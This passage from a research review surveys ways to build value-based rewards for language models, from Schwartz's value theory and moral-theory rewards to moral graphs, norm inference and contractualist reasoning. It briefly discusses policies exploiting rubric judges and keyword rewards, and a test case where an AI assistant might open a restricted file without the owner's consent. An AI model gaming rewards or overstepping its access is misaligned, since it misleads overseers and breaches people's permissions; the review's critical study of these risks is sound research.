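Other defenses try to give the policy less to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using checks that a program can run wherever possible, and giving the judge only the context it needs for each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose deciding when to stop training by comparing the probability the policy assigns to a set of good answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In their runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores, while the training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end.

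Policies can exploit learned reward models as well as written criteria. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier research found the same rise and fall in quality with learned reward models. With separate written criteria, researchers can at least find out which ones a policy only appears to satisfy.

It is still unclear how well the rubric based on Claude's constitution would work in reinforcement learning, which Gaebler and colleagues leave to future work. They selected answers from fixed sets of candidates, and grading errors still let some sycophantic answers through. In reinforcement learning, the policy would have many more opportunities to find such errors because it could search for new answers.

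## How can a theory of value be attached to preference training?

The rubric built from Claude's constitution used 329 criteria to list kinds of behavior. A theory of value offers a shorter list meant to be complete. Psychologists have proposed small sets of values that they think cover what motivates people, and moral philosophers have proposed general accounts of right action. Researchers have used both kinds of theory in preference training, as a target for a model's outputs, as part of the reward model, or as the reward itself.

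### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the psychological work relies on Schwartz, whose distinction between values and norms came up at the start. His best-known list has ten values in four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism |

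The tenth value, hedonism, lies between the first two groups. Benevolence concerns the people close to someone, while universalism concerns the welfare of everyone.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbors such as conformity and security share a motive, so people can usually pursue them together. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when someone has to choose between a promotion (achievement) and time to help a friend (benevolence). In his theory, people everywhere recognize all of the values but differ in how much importance they give to each, and the theory itself does not rank them.

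A later version divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured these with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which contains 57 short descriptions of people. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 to 6. Because some people give high ratings to everything, each respondent's overall average is subtracted from their score for each value. Someone who averages 4.2 overall and 5.2 on security gets +1.0 for security.

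### Moving outputs toward a target

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, proposed using the ten values as coordinates for a chatbot's answers. They took 2,500 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, with two answers to each. For each value, GPT-4 labeled an answer +1 if it supported the value, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if there was no clear connection. The researchers repeated the labeling with five different prompts and took the majority label. Where the labels differed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology chose the final one.

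One question asked how much hitmen cost. One answer pointed out that hiring a hitman is illegal and offered help, and it got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. Another gave a price range and got +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security.

Yao and colleagues then trained language models to predict the ten labels. The last step of their plan was to choose a target point and train a policy to bring its answers closer to it. The first version of the paper described this step without carrying it out or fixing a formula, but a natural one is

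$$r(x,y) = -\lVert v(x,y) - t \rVert$$

where $v$ is the answer's vector of ten labels and $t$ is the target. If the target is +1 for conformity, security and benevolence and 0 for everything else, the refusal scores 0. The price list differs by 2 on two values and by 1 on two others, so it scores $-\sqrt{10}$, or about −3.2.

Under this formula, a correct answer to a long-division problem scores $-\sqrt{3}$, or about −1.7, because it has no connection with any of the ten values. The policy could score higher by adding a remark about safety and kindness. The formula also doesn't account for the values' positions on the circle. If the target is tradition alone, an answer that expresses only its neighbor, conformity, scores the same as one that expresses only stimulation, which lies on the other side.

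The best model's predictions were 83 percent accurate overall, but 94 percent accurate for stimulation and 63 percent for benevolence. Stimulation rarely came up in the data, so always predicting "no connection" would have been right most of the time. A reward would depend heavily on benevolence, which came up often.

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed target by starting from an existing answer. The researchers found that training models on mathematics, medicine or law unintentionally shifted the models' measured values, so their system leaves the original language model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its answers. One component estimates the original answer's position on Schwartz's ten values. Another converts an instruction, such as a request to make the answer more conservation-oriented, into a shift along those dimensions. Adding the shift to the original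 position gives the target $t$.

The rewriting model produces several versions of each answer, and training favors the versions that earn more than the group's average. (This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.) The reward is

$$r = \left(\frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert} + 1\right) + c$$

where $v$ is the position of the rewritten answer and $c$ measures whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the two vectors and not on their length. An answer that mentions security faintly and one that insists on it can therefore earn the same reward, as long as the mix of values is the same.

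Training raised the cosine similarity from 0.67 to 0.71. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 0.75 with prompting alone, but with a detailed prompt its rewrites often changed the content, and its consistency score fell to 0.49. The trained rewriter scored 0.87 on consistency, but this comparison somewhat favors it because the researchers had trained it with rewards from the same kind of consistency check used in the test.

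### Choosing the values that matter for a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, deal directly with the long-division problem. For each question, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's own score from the questionnaire:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

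The two values with the highest products become the targets. If no value is relevant, the system leaves the answer alone.

Suppose a user scores +1.2 on benevolence, +0.9 on achievement and −0.8 on tradition, and asks whether to accept a promotion that would mean missing family dinners. If achievement is central to the question (weight 1) and the other two values are partly relevant (weight 0.5), multiplying each score by its weight gives 0.6 for benevolence, 0.9 for achievement and −0.4 for tradition. Achievement becomes the first target, although the user cares more about benevolence in general.

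The researchers tested several ways of conveying the target values to a model. The simplest was to name them in the prompt, along with relevant values that the user ranks low. They also trained a small add-on to the model for each value, using direct preference optimization on pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value strongly. A third method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector for each value to the model's internal activations while it writes. The norms in such a system are explicit in the training pairs and during use, and there is no separate reward model.

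The test used 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, and requests for advice in which two values conflicted. One language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's own ranking. Another model judged whether the answer's reasoning supported its advice.

| What the system used | Correlation with the user's values | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
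|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two targets in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Two targets in the prompt, with activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Two targets in the prompt, with trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details added almost nothing, much as Elle found with reward models. Two well-chosen values were more useful than all 19. The system worked least well for users who put self-enhancement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect earlier training made the model cautious and considerate by default, which would make values such as power harder to bring out.

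The effect was much smaller in human ratings than in automatic ones. Fifty-one people rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly answers expressed particular values. Naming the target values in the prompt raised their score from 4.44 to 4.62, while scores for other values did not change. The researchers did not run this check on the trained add-ons, which might have done better. They also measured whether the advice matched a user's profile but not whether users found it more helpful, and someone who values power may still want an adviser who questions that.

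### Which attributes predict a community's preferences?

A theory of value can also be part of the model that predicts preferences. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) does this with comments from Reddit, where each community (a subreddit) has its own expectations and users vote comments up or down. The model predicts which of two comments got the higher net vote, using 19 attributes: Schwartz's ten values and nine features of communication, such as politeness, humor, sarcasm and directness.

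The researchers first had a large language model rewrite comments to change one attribute and keep the rest the same as far as possible. For example, a comment might have a very formal and a very casual version. For each attribute, they then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a small model to tell which version had more of it. This is close to the targeted comparisons that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend.

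They then trained the preference model on the votes. For each comment, the model combines its own internal representation $h$ with those of the 19 attribute models:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i=1}^{19} \alpha_i h_i$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the comment and its context, so sarcasm can count for more in one community than in another.

| Model | Average accuracy in 45 communities |
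|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 57.9% |
| Standard reward model | 80.9% |
| Earlier model that also uses the time of posting | 83.7% |
| Attribute scores added as text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues report a 46.6 percent relative improvement over GPT-4o ($84.9/57.9 = 1.466$). Most of the difference comes from training on the communities' votes, which GPT-4o did not have. Adding the attributes raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, from 83.7 to 84.9. Accuracy was 84.5 percent with the communication features alone and 84.4 percent with Schwartz's values alone, so either set provided most of that gain.

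Some effects are larger than the averages suggest. In r/humor, the communication features raised accuracy from 87.3 to 91.8 percent, while Schwartz's values raised it only to 88.6 percent. The attributes with the highest weights usually fit the community's purpose.

| Community | Attributes with the highest weights |
|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Verbosity, stimulation |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Sarcasm, directness |
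| r/RoastMe | Directness, sarcasm |
| r/femalefashionadvice | Hedonism, tradition |

Supportiveness had its greatest influence in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support group for people with difficult parents.

Because these weights are always positive, they measure how much the model uses an attribute, not whether the community likes it. Li and colleagues checked the direction separately for some attributes. In r/AskHistorians, verbosity had a weak positive correlation with preferences (0.12). The finished system does not use the attribute models. During training, the researchers withheld the attribute information increasingly often so that the preference model would learn to work without it. This saves computation, but it means that nobody can change the reward by editing the weight on an attribute such as sarcasm.

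Votes are also an imperfect record of norms. A joke can be popular in a community whose members would agree that it broke the rules. Voting patterns change quickly too. The model was trained on data from 2022, and its accuracy on comments from January 2023 was only 69.3 percent. The standard reward model's accuracy fell further, to 56.2 percent.

### Ethical theories as rewards

Developers can turn theories from moral philosophy into rewards without collecting ratings, because the theories provide criteria for evaluating actions. The utilitarian criterion is how much good an action produces for everyone affected, and the deontological criterion is whether the action respects duties and prohibitions. Researchers call a reward based on such a criterion intrinsic because it comes from the agent's own moral standard rather than from the points it wins.

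Tennant and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, built utilitarian and deontological rewards for language models that play simple games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The deontological reward subtracts 3 points if the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The table uses illustrative payoffs, with the model's own payoff first.

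| This round | Payoffs | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward, if the partner cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the model cooperates | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the model defects | 4, 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −3 |

A selfish player does better in any single round by defecting, whatever the partner does. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating is always better by 2 points. The deontological reward also favors cooperation if the partner cooperated last round, but if the partner defected, it is 0 for every action, so the model may retaliate or forgive. The two rewards therefore produce the same behavior toward a cooperative partner but can produce different behavior toward an uncooperative one.

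In games, a program can compute these rewards exactly, so a model cannot earn them by fooling a judge. But most moral problems do not come with a table of payoffs. An and Du (2026) also object in *MoralReason* that Tennant's models were tested on games similar to those used in training, which makes it hard to know whether the models had learned a general principle.

An and Du used dilemmas in ordinary language, such as whether a soldier should kill a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas, each with two options, from the standpoint of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which asks what an action shows about a person's character. In the soldier's case, the utilitarian verdict was to kill and the other two were not to. They kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing,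 and trained a separate copy of a small language model for each framework.

In *MoralReason*, each answer contains some reasoning and a decision. The answer earns 3 points if the decision matches the framework, loses 1 if it doesn't, and loses 3 if the decision is unclear. It also earns 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. A wrong decision therefore earns at most $-1 + 2 = 1$, less than the 3 points for a right decision with no keywords. But a right decision with the expected vocabulary earns up to 5, even if the words have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The reward checks the reasoning only for its vocabulary, although *MoralReason* describes this as training at the level of reasoning.

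The test prompts did not mention any framework. An and Du calculated how well the model's choices matched each framework and converted these figures into scores that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}$$

Here $s^f$ is the level of agreement with framework $f$, and $\tau$ controls how much the formula exaggerates differences between levels. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, agreement levels of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A high score means that agreement is higher with that framework than with the others, not that the model follows it in that share of cases.

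| Framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian result is good evidence that training on about a hundred dilemmas can change a model's choices in new ones. The deontological score rose by 0.450, but it peaked halfway through training and then declined. An and Du picked each best score using the 50 test dilemmas, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

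Training toward virtue ethics only lowered the score. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned toward virtue ethics and had little to gain. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a score of 0.586 leaves plenty of room for improvement. Any explanation is hard to test with this design, because each dilemma has two options and three frameworks. At least two frameworks always favor the same option, and if the model picks it, we can't tell from its choice which of them it is following. The clinic has the same problem with politeness and compliance.

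The labels also reflect how one language model, Claude, interprets each theory. Two deontologists can disagree about the wounded soldier if they recognize different duties, so a policy trained on Claude's labels learns only one reading of deontology.

### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

The methods so far take the meaning of each value from a theory or from a language model's understanding of it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with only the names of the values. They first learn what each value means in a given setting, assuming that everyone there agrees on that meaning, and then learn how much weight each person or software agent gives to each value.

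Their example is a driver with two routes. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are negative because they represent costs.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, even though it is slower and the driver cares more about efficiency than sustainability. The driver would take the city route only if efficiency counted at least 2.7 times as much as sustainability.

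To learn what a value means, the researchers collect comparisons about that value alone, such as which route is more sustainable. Each comparison must include the size of the difference, because a ranking alone would show that the city route is more efficient but not whether its advantage is large enough to make up for the extra fuel. They fit a separate reward to each value using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the size of the difference in place of a simple choice.

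Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's observed behavior to a reward that would explain it. Here the rewards for the individual values are already known, so the method only has to find the weights that would lead an agent to behave in the same way.

Two simulations tested this method. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers choose routes through a road network based on part of Shanghai, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights led to the same routes as the true weights, but some of the learned weights were wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

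The error arises because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so drivers who want to save time often take the same routes as drivers who want to save fuel. The mistake is harmless in that network. But if the drivers switched to electric cars, the fast roads might no longer save energy, and the method would wrongly predict that a driver who wants to save time will make sacrifices for sustainability. Naming the values does not solve the problem of identifying them from choices.

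The simulations also favor the method, because the simulated agents added up their values with fixed weights, as the method assumes, and the researchers used the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behavior. People may not behave like this, and they may not agree on what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention that "fairness" can refer to balanced give and take or to an equal division of work. If two people use the word in these different senses, the first step would average their meanings, and the second would misestimate how much each person cares about fairness.

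### Do dimensions made for people fit outputs?

Schwartz's theory concerns motives that guide a person across many situations, but most of the methods above apply it to a single piece of text. The hitman example shows why this is difficult. GPT-4 attributed achievement to a price list for hitmen, apparently because the answer completed the task. In Schwartz's theory, achievement means personal success, and it is unclear whose success that is. A refusal might express conformity, security or benevolence, and the text alone may not show which.

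Readers find it hard to judge how strongly an answer reflects a value. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, human ratings and automatic ones had a correlation of 0.48. On a scale from 1 (the answer does not reflect the value at all) to 6, people gave an average of 3.2 to values that the system had classified as irrelevant to the question. The dimensions do capture some real differences, since ratings rose for the targeted values and not for the others. But they are noisy as a training signal, and a policy would have many errors to exploit.

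Defenders of the approach can point out that a dimension can be useful without describing a motive. Yao and colleagues found that safe and unsafe answers mostly occupied different regions of the ten-dimensional space, and that bias and toxicity were strongly associated with universalism. This supports using the dimensions to sort outputs, but it doesn't show that a policy trained to reach a point in that space would treat people well in situations where nobody had checked the labels.

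### Do survey answers carry over to behavior?

Another shared assumption is that questionnaire answers predict how a person or model will act. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested this in language models. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and trained models to give the lowest rating to statements about one value while keeping their usual ratings for the rest. They then checked whether this training also changed how the models judged real conflicts, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

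In one case, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. The researchers measured how the probabilities of the possible verdicts shifted. On their scale, moving 10 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite counts as a gain of 20.

The average gains in the three models were 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5. Of the seven values with enough posts to test, self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism carried over in all three models. Power carried over in only one. Conformity carried over in none, although the models had learned to give it low ratings in the survey.

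The wording of the statements was part of the reason. Most statements about conformity described restraint or obedience, while those about other values more often described doing something. When the researchers rewrote the conformity statements to be more active, the gain became positive in all three models, though it stayed below 4. Rewriting the universalism statements to be less active changed one model's gain from 14.6 to −11.8. The name of a value is therefore a poor guide to what the training will do, because rephrasing the statements can reverse the effect.

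This matters particularly for social norms because many of them require restraint, such as not interrupting or not pushing in, and statements of that kind transferred worst.

The experiment tested only language models, and Schwartz's questionnaires have a much longer record with people. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may connect a survey answer to its practical implications more reliably.

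### Choosing a theory is a value judgment

Yao and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory partly because researchers have tested it in many cultures, which is good evidence that it describes people well. But describing what people value doesn't determine what an AI system should value. The theory lists both power and benevolence without ranking one above the other, so someone has to choose the target values. Yao and colleagues suggest taking them from experts, the average answers of a nation or culture, or the individual user. Each option reflects a different view about who should have authority over the system. A national average would also build in whatever the majority values now, so users who disagree with the majority would get a system aligned to values they don't share.

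Following each user's own profile avoids that problem, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice tailored to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company or political campaign could use the same profile to manipulate that person. They recommend telling users when an answer has been adapted to their values.

Ethical theories do supply verdicts, so the choice between them matters more. An and Du's three frameworks are all Western, and the researchers looked for ones that would give conflicting verdicts on the dilemmas. Selecting for conflict is sensible in an experiment but gives no reason to deploy any of the frameworks. The mathematics can also favor some theories over others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add up values with fixed weights, so a large enough gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another. Such a sum cannot represent a duty that no benefit can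 outweigh.

The best defense of using a theory is that every reward model involves choices like these. Developers who pool ratings from contractors also decide whose values count, but they don't state that decision. A named theory at least gives critics a stated position to dispute. This defense is strongest where the named values determine the reward, as in Tennant's games, and weaker for *PrefPalette*, whose finished model no longer uses its attributes.

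A value profile also leaves many norms undecided. Two people in the deli line could both rank universalism first and conformity second, and still disagree about whether the customer who dropped a spoon may go straight to the counter. The answer depends on what people in line expect of one another, which none of Schwartz's dimensions measures.

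## Can a reward represent the reasons behind a norm?

Whether a dropped spoon justifies skipping the line depends partly on why people queue, but ratings, rubric weights and positions on Schwartz's circle all leave out that reason. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent such reasons using what they call thick models of value. A thick model specifies what counts as a value or norm and how values relate, but leaves open which ones people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say.

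The proposal has three aims. The first is to separate values and norms from other influences on behavior, so that nobody mistakes compulsive scrolling for a wish for connection. The second is to represent what people value together. Political debate about education, for instance, centers on test scores and leaves the shared goal of raising creative, well-rounded citizens unstated. The third is to apply values in new situations, which should be easier if the system also has the justification for each value.

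Edelman and colleagues describe four ways of limiting what counts.

| Requirement | Something that passes | Something that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It has the right subject or format, such as being part of living well | Closeness with a friend | Acquiring wealth as a means to something else |
| It has a basis in a community's practices | Waiting one's turn in a line | A trend that many follow and nobody thinks binding |
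| It serves a basic function across many situations | Honesty, which helps many people in many settings | A preference that suits one person on one occasion |
| It improves on another value or norm | Respect for the listener, if it explains when honesty should outweigh tact | A change that comes only from outside pressure |

These requirements can conflict. For example, a community may firmly accept a norm of shunning outsiders, which meets the requirement of practice but probably not that of function. Many theories combine several requirements, so anyone building a thick model has to decide which one takes priority.

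Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and say it has few implementations. Three of the projects they cite are specific enough to examine, but each shares at least one author with the proposal, so none is independent support for it.

### Asking people what they pay attention to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

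In their trial, each participant chose one of three requests that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, or asked for a story from the participant's life.

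The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", which lists what a person attends to when choosing by a particular value. The card for igniting curiosity, for example, includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A card is more specific than a single word. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can produce one card about matching claims to the evidence, another about preventing misunderstandings and a third about speaking from the heart.

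Participants then judged which values were wiser. Value A counts as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances B with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labeled it with the context. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

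Three values from the homework request show how this works: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that when motivation is the issue, curiosity is a wiser value than discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity leads to it more effectively. They did not rank curiosity against the family environment, because moving from one to the other only changes the focus.

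To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows. In a simple version with $n$ values, the score of value $v$ is

$$s_v = \frac{1-d}{n} + d\left(\sum_{u \to v}\frac{s_u}{k_u} + \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $k_u$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, $D$ is the total score of the values with no arrows leaving them, and $d$ is usually 0.85. The last column below adds an imaginary arrow from curiosity to the family environment.

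| Value | Score with the one real arrow | Score with the imaginary arrow added |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

With the extra arrow, curiosity and the family environment each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows would produce a tie. PageRank puts the family environment first because its arrow comes from a value that participants also judged wiser than another. In the middle column, the family environment scores no higher than discipline, although participants never judged it less wise than anything. A low score can mean that participants judged a value less wise than another or that they never compared it. Ranking values separately for each context, as the researchers do, reduces this problem.

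### What the 89 percent figure measures

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The arrows directly connect fewer than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs of values. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) lists ten teams that the company funded to work on methods of this kind, and Klingefjord and colleagues credit the program for its support.

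The best-known result is that 89 percent of participants thought the outcome was fair. The researchers showed each participant their own value beside two neighbors from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position. They describe the answers in the abstract as a judgment that the whole graph was fair, and in an appendix as an endorsement of the winning value over one's own. Edelman and colleagues go further and say that 89 percent found both the process and the output fair. But participants saw only three of the 85 values and were asked only about the position of their own. Wide acceptance of that position is still notable on subjects as divisive as abortion.

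The evidence that the values carry over to new situations is weaker. Participants saw cards from their own request mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own request and 38.3 percent of the others. But the researchers had selected cards from the other requests that resembled the participant's own value, so these were the ones most likely to fit.

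Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would bring out relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This is what the method should do, although the result covers only one value.

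### Learning norms from what people give up

A moral graph can supply a reason for a norm, but it does not record whether anyone follows the norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) instead infers norms from behavior. It uses Markov games, in which several agents act in a shared environment and each collects its own reward. It adds norms, which are rules that classify an agent's conduct as compliant or not, and each agent assumes that the others mostly follow the same norms. If the others keep giving up something they want, a shared norm may explain why.

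An agent's reward then becomes, in a slightly simplified form,

$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\,C(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here $R$ is what the agent gains for itself, $P(\nu)$ is its confidence that norm $\nu$ exists, $C(\nu)$ is the cost of breaking that norm, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if its conduct $h$ breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The formula closely resembles the earlier one for the woman in the deli line, but uses a probability instead of her yes-or-no belief about what others expect. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norm-augmented Markov games can be used to estimate that probability from behavior.

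The estimate comes from Bayes' rule. After seeing an action $a$, the agent updates its confidence to

$$P(\nu \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)}{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu) + P(a \mid \text{no } \nu)\,(1 - P(\nu))}$$

The observing agent works out how likely the action is with and without the norm by planning from the other agent's point of view. Suppose it sees a hungry agent walk past an apple on a neighbor's land. If the hungry agent would do this 90 percent of the time under a norm against taking such apples and 30 percent of the time otherwise, one observation raises the observer's confidence in the norm from 5 percent to 14 percent. Six such observations in total raise it to 97 percent. Then seeing someone take an apple lowers it to 85 percent.

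In the experiments, agents gathered apples beside a river, and the apples grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that required cleaners to clean the river. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, while earlier methods that adjust habits by trial and error needed millions of steps.

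The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of those it accepted were real. Some of the errors were near-duplicates, such as the right rule with a different threshold for dirt. Others came from accidental patterns. For example, the cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was very dirty. It also missed a real obligation for farmers to pay cleaners, apparently because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

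Norms did make the group better off, with agents collecting more apples and fewer fields drying up. When new agents replaced old ones, the group kept its prohibition on overpicking even with lifespans of only 50 steps, but lost its obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. Obligations applied only to certain roles, so newcomers had fewer chances to see anyone fulfill them. Agents that started with no norms still converged on shared ones, many of them useless, such as not moving while facing east.

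As in Bicchieri's theory, compliance here depends on beliefs about what others do. But the agents infer only that a norm exists, not why it exists. An agent that has learned not to take a neighbor's apples has no basis for deciding what to do if the neighbor is away and the apples are about to rot.

### Asking what everyone would agree to

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide such cases. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Actual negotiation is usually too slow, so Levine and colleagues suggest faster approximations. An AI system could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that earlier agreements support. The system can rely on a rule in familiar cases but should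 think more about unusual cases with high stakes.

Edelman and colleagues apply this to an AI moderator on a social platform, where the rule is to remove slurs. When someone uses a slur to attack another user, the rule and a simulated negotiation among the affected users give the same answer, so the moderator can just apply the rule. But members of a minority sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves as a sign of identity. Applying the rule to them would ban the people it was meant to protect, so a moderator that considers what the affected users would agree to would probably make an exception.

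Levine and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement by multiplying everyone's gains from it, a standard solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed. The system chooses the method of deciding, $m$, that maximizes

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the policy that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain compared with having no agreement, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. The numbers in this example are invented.

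| Policy | Gain for the group using the word | Gain for other users | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every use | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove insults and allow reclaimed uses | 4 | 3 | 12 |

If we subtract 1 for applying the rule and 3 for simulating a negotiation, the rule has a net value of 3 and the negotiation has a net value of 9, so the moderator should simulate the negotiation. For an ordinary insult, both methods lead to removal, so the moderator should apply the rule because it has the smaller deduction.

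A technical problem with the formula is that its result depends on an arbitrary choice of units, which should not affect how much thought a case deserves. If someone measures one group's gains on a scale ten times smaller, the second policy is still three times as good as the first, but the products fall to 0.4 and 1.2, and the rule now comes out ahead. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make the idea precise, and their experiment does not use it.

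In that experiment, they prompted four language models to judge 240 cases involving AI agents. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule would bring a small benefit to one party. In the 120 hard cases, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one hard case, an AI research assistant can win a million-dollar grant for a whole research group by opening a restricted file whose owner is unreachable. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods were usually accurate and used an intermediate amount.

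These results show that prompts can make a model use different methods of moral reasoning, but they are poor evidence that its judgments are right. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to decide on the same basis. The prompt also told them to assume their answer would not set a precedent. This omission is serious for AI agents because thousands of copies of a model may face similar cases and make the same choice. The file's owner might agree to one exception and still reject a policy of letting AI assistants open restricted files whenever they expect the owner to approve.

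### From a reason to a reward

All three projects could contribute to a reward, but researchers have built only some of the links.

| Project | Possible use in training | What researchers have built |
|---|---|---|
| Moral graph | Winning values guide the labels or serve as criteria | The graph, and a related model trained on synthetic conversations |
| Norm-augmented Markov games | The reward includes a penalty for probable breaches | Simulated agents that plan with this penalty |
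| Resource-rational contractualism | Simulated agreements that people have approved serve as labels | Prompts at the time of use |

For the moral graph, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the winning value for the context and having people or a language model rate how well each answer follows it. The items on a values card could serve as the criteria. They also suggest generating an answer for each value and training a reward model to rank the answers in the same order as the values. They tried neither plan in the study, and Edelman and colleagues state that using the winning values to write or choose responses is not part of the elicitation method.

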